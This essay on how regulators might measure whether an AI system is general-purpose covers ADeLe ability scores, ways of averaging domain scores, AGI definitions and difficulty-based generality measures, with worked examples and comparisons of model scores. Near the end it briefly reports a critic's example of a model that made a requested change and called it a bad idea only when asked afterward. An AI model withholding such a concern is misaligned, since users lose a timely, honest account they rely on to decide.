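The evaluator first excludes any model that cannot take instructions for flexible tasks, whether as text, speech or a few worked examples. The remaining models answer questions from ADeLe ("annotated demand levels"), a test method from *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025).

ADeLe rates each question by how much of each ability it demands, from 0 for none to 5 or more. In a well-known psychology puzzle, Anne moves Sally's marble while Sally is away. Asking where Sally will look for it might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. Zhou and colleagues wrote 18 rating guides, five of them for knowledge of different subjects. A language model applied the guides to 16,108 questions, producing 289,944 ratings, and the researchers compared its ratings with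 human ones.

The evaluator then groups a model's answers by demand level. To measure reasoning at level 3, the evaluator takes the questions rated 3 for reasoning, drops any rated above 3 for another ability, and calculates the share the model got right. Without this filter, a model could seem bad at reasoning because it didn't know enough chemistry. The ability score is the level at which the model succeeds half the time. If a model got 60% right at level 3 and 40% at level 4, its score would be about 3.5.

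A set of such scores can also explain failures. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, a model with scores of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four abilities faces a question that demands 0, 4, 1 and 0. It will probably fail, because its second ability is two levels too low.

Burden and colleagues would then recalibrate the scale against people, so that only one person in 10 can answer a level 1 question, one in 1,000 a level 3 question, and so on. At level 5, evaluators would need about 100,000 volunteers to expect a single correct answer, so Burden and colleagues suggest testing people on easier questions and extrapolating. The choice of volunteers also matters, because a science question looks easier if most volunteers have science degrees.

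This scale measures how rare a skill is, which is different from competence. A model at level 4 would get half marks on questions that only one person in 10,000 can answer, but far more people than that can write a competent business letter.

### Combining the scores

The last step combines the four scores into one. Suppose, as an invented example, that a model scores 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. There are three common ways to average them:

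- arithmetic mean: (0.9 + 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.1) ÷ 4 = 0.70
- geometric mean: (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1)^(1/4) ≈ 0.52
- harmonic mean: 4 ÷ (1/0.9 + 1/0.9 + 1/0.9 + 1/0.1) = 0.30

A weak domain lowers the harmonic mean most, because the formula divides by each score. The three strong domains add about 1.1 each to the sum in the brackets, and the weak one adds 10. The table compares this model with three others, all invented.

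| Invented system | Scores | Arithmetic | Geometric | Harmonic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good at everything | 0.7, 0.7, 0.7, 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| One gap | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.30 |
| Poor at everything | 0.3, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| One strength | 0.9, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.07 |

The arithmetic mean gives the model with one gap the same score as the model that is good at everything, while the harmonic mean gives it the same score as the model that is poor at everything. The second result seems worse, since a model that excels in three domains out of four is hardly narrow. The model with a single strength is the narrow one, and all three means put it far below a threshold of 0.5. Even a perfect score in one domain and zeros elsewhere would give an arithmetic mean of only 0.25. So a legislator who only wants to exclude systems with one ability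 doesn't need an average that heavily penalizes weak domains.

A regulator could also set a pass mark for each domain and count the passes instead of averaging the scores. With a pass mark of 0.5, the model with one gap would qualify under a rule that requires three passes, but not under one that requires all four.

### What 15 language models scored

Burden and colleagues applied the three means to 15 language models, using ADeLe scores without the proposed human calibration. The table shows results for six of the models.

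| Model | Arithmetic | Geometric | Harmonic |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.30 | 2.28 | 2.26 |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion parameters | 3.73 | 3.71 | 3.70 |
| GPT-4o | 3.90 | 3.87 | 3.84 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Qwen, 14 billion parameters | 4.13 | 4.11 | 4.09 |
| o1-mini | 4.44 | 4.42 | 4.40 |
| o1 | 5.33 | 5.26 | 5.19 |

The choice of mean made little difference because each model's scores were fairly even, but the threshold mattered much more. By the published means, eight of the 15 models pass at a threshold of 3.0 or 3.5, four at 4.0 and only o1 at 4.5, whichever mean the regulator uses. Burden and colleagues suggest the arithmetic mean for its simplicity. They do not prescribe a threshold, but they say that 4.0 fits regulatory expectations well and includes models that people intuitively consider general-purpose, such as GPT-4o. However, their table lists GPT-4o at 3.90,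 which is below that threshold.

The distilled 14-billion-parameter model would pass, ahead of GPT-4o and a Llama model almost 30 times its size. This may be because the four domains leave out knowledge. Zhou and colleagues found that knowledge scores depend mostly on a model's size, while models trained to reason at length do better at logic and abstraction. A small model that reasons well but has little medical or legal knowledge can therefore score highly and still fail at many tasks people want done.

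The number of domains a model must pass also changed the results for models near the threshold. Burden and colleagues suggest requiring about three of the four, since even the best models have occasional blind spots. In their analysis, though, they split comprehension and reasoning into two parts each and counted passes out of six, so those two domains had twice the weight of the others.

A bigger limitation is that all 15 were language models. The results show how the framework ranks language models, but not whether it separates them from a chess engine or a transcription service. The three means might also give more conflicting results for systems with less even abilities. The models are also old. The ADeLe Team acknowledges in a 2026 account of the method that developers have since released much more powerful ones. Today's leading models would presumably pass any of these thresholds.

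### Ten domains and a missing memory

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) measure how close AI's cognitive abilities are to those of a well-educated adult. They also start from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, but use ten domains, each worth 10% of the total: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing and speed. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5, released in 2025, scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for storing long-term memories.

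Hendrycks and colleagues add up the domain scores, in effect taking their arithmetic mean. They warn that a system could score a total of 90% while having a form of "amnesia", and recommend also publishing the score for each domain.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that adding lets strengths hide such failures. The three means above belong to one family:

M(p) = ((s₁^p + … + sₙ^p) ÷ n)^(1/p)

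The formula gives the arithmetic mean when p is 1, the harmonic mean when p is −1, and the geometric mean in the limit as p approaches 0. Fourati averages the results over every p from −1 to 1. GPT-5 scores 58% with the arithmetic mean (one point more than Hendrycks and colleagues report), 16% with the geometric mean, 0% with the harmonic mean and 24% with Fourati's average.

The 16% is partly an artefact of how Fourati handled a score of zero. A zero would make the geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaced it with one millionth of full marks. Replacing it with 1% of full marks would give about 39%. A harmonic mean would be a poor basis for a legal category, because GPT-5 would count as having no generality even though people wanted many different results from it.

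### Easy tasks before hard ones

The schemes above all require someone to divide ability into domains. In 2021, José Hernández-Orallo, who co-wrote the Joint Research Centre study, and other researchers introduced a measure that uses difficulty instead. Under this measure, a system is general if it solves all the tasks up to some level of difficulty before it starts to fail.

Let ψ(h) be the share of tasks of difficulty h that a system solves. Its capability Ψ is the area under this curve, and H is the average difficulty of the tasks it solves, with each level of difficulty counting equally. Then

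spread = √(Ψ × (2H − Ψ)), and generality = 1 ÷ spread

Suppose difficulty runs from 0 to 4. One system solves everything up to difficulty 2 and nothing harder. It has Ψ = 2 and H = 1, so its spread is 0 and its generality is infinite. Another solves half the tasks at every level. It has the same capability, but H = 2, so its spread is 2 and its generality is 0.5. Specialists tend to resemble the second system. In tests on letter-series puzzles, two programs built around arithmetic progressions did very well overall but were less general than most human participants, because they solved some hard series and missed easy ones that followed other patterns.

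*On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) builds on this measure but defines spread as the square root of ∫(h − h̄)²ψ(h)dh, where h̄ is the average difficulty of solved tasks. Under this definition, a system that solves everything up to difficulty 4 has a spread of about 2.3, while one that solves everything up to difficulty 2 has a spread of about 0.8, so the system that can do more oddly counts as less general. The 2021 formula gives both a spread of zero.

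Neither formula specifies which tasks to include. A maze solver that completes every maze up to a certain size and none beyond it is perfectly general if the test consists only of mazes. If the test also includes translation and arithmetic, the solver fails even the easiest questions in both. A regulator who used this measure would still need a list of tasks and a way to compare the difficulty of a maze with that of a translation.

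### Scoring the maze solver

The first step of the framework by Burden and colleagues excludes a maze solver before scoring, because users can't instruct it to do anything except solve mazes. This step depends on what users can ask a system to do and has little to do with mental ability, so it is closer to the finished-product test than to the rest of the framework.

Suppose a regulator skipped that step. Finding a route is a kind of search, so the solver might score 0.9 on attention and search in a test made of mazes. This hardly matters if its other scores are near zero, as the system with one strength shows, but a second high score could be a problem. Burden and colleagues define logical reasoning partly as applying rules or systematic steps to solve problems, and a lenient evaluator could say that a maze solver does that. With scores of 0.9, 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, its arithmetic mean would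 be 0.475, just below a threshold of 0.5. Its harmonic mean would be 0.09, so using that stricter mean would help in this case.

The maze solver would also pass two domains. Burden and colleagues at one point give "2+" as an example of a sufficient number of passes, which would make the solver general-purpose. Their later suggestion of three out of four is much safer.

### Systems unlike people

Human abilities may be the wrong categories for AI. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind paper, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) propose their own list of ten faculties, including metacognition (knowing and controlling one's own thinking) and social cognition. They would compare AI with a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. But they think that some parts of human cognition probably don't matter for AI, and that AI systems probably have processes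 humans lack.

Researchers disagree about which human abilities to include when measuring AI. Zhou and colleagues consider working memory and processing speed uninformative about machines, but Hendrycks and colleagues give them a fifth of the total score. GPT-5 lost 43 points overall, 13 of them on these two abilities.

Statistical analysis hasn't produced an agreed list of AI's own abilities either. According to the ADeLe Team, three analyses of language models' test results found one, two and three underlying abilities. The method detects only differences between the models tested, so it misses any ability that all of them have or that none has. The ADeLe Team therefore chose its list in advance, and argues that the choice matters little as long as researchers check how well the list predicts performance. That may be true for prediction, but in a law the choice of domains can decide whether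 a company has legal duties.

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including the AI researcher Yann LeCun, reject human intelligence as a model of generality. They argue that evolution specialised people for survival, and that people seem general to themselves only because they cannot see their own blind spots. Even Magnus Carlsen plays chess badly by a computer's standards. Goldfeder and colleagues therefore call the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues inconsistent, because it treats a specialised mind as the measure of generality.

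This is a fair objection to the word "general", but a law on AI can reasonably judge systems by what is useful to people. The objection is stronger for models such as ESM3. Nobody can fill in the missing part of a protein by thinking about it, so human test results provide no scale for that skill, and none of the four domains covers it. ESM3 might even fail the first step, depending on whether its keywords count as instructions. If it did, the framework would exclude it, as the Commission's language criterion does.

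### Whether a high score predicts usefulness

ADeLe predicts which test questions a model will get right. The usual measure, AUROC, is the chance that a prediction ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, so guessing gives 0.5. Burden and colleagues say ADeLe "routinely" reaches 0.85 or higher, but in the ADeLe Team's results, only five of the 15 models reached 0.85 on new questions from familiar tasks. On unfamiliar tasks, only GPT-4o did, and the lowest figure was 0.73. Microsoft's *ADeLe* gives an accuracy of about 88% on new tasks for GPT-4o and a large Llama model, but this is closer to the team's figures for familiar tasks. The predictions are still good, and better than those of the alternatives Zhou and colleagues tried.

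Dhar and colleagues are more sceptical of intelligence tests. They found that models' results on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, correlated only weakly with people's preferences between models and with performance on practical tasks. They recommend measuring performance across many tasks directly, without assuming any hidden ability. Their evidence applies more to puzzle tests than to ADeLe, which takes its questions from a wide range of existing benchmarks.

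Neither kind of test shows that anyone wants the results. Hendrycks and colleagues say that they measure abilities, not economically valuable know-how, and that their score does not directly predict automation. Burnell and colleagues say that ability tests cannot replace tests of the work a system will do. They want to measure what a system tends to do as well as what it can do. An online critique, *A bad definition of AGI*, gives an example of the difference. A model made a change its user asked for, and said the change was a bad idea only when asked about it afterwards.

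Ability scores could still save a regulator work. Testing every model on a list of, say, 300 valuable tasks would be slow. The regulator could instead use a model's ability scores to predict which tasks it can do well, then test it only on the tasks where the prediction is uncertain. Legal status would still depend on how many valuable tasks the model can do well, so an error in the ability scores would matter only if it led the regulator to skip a test that would have changed that status.
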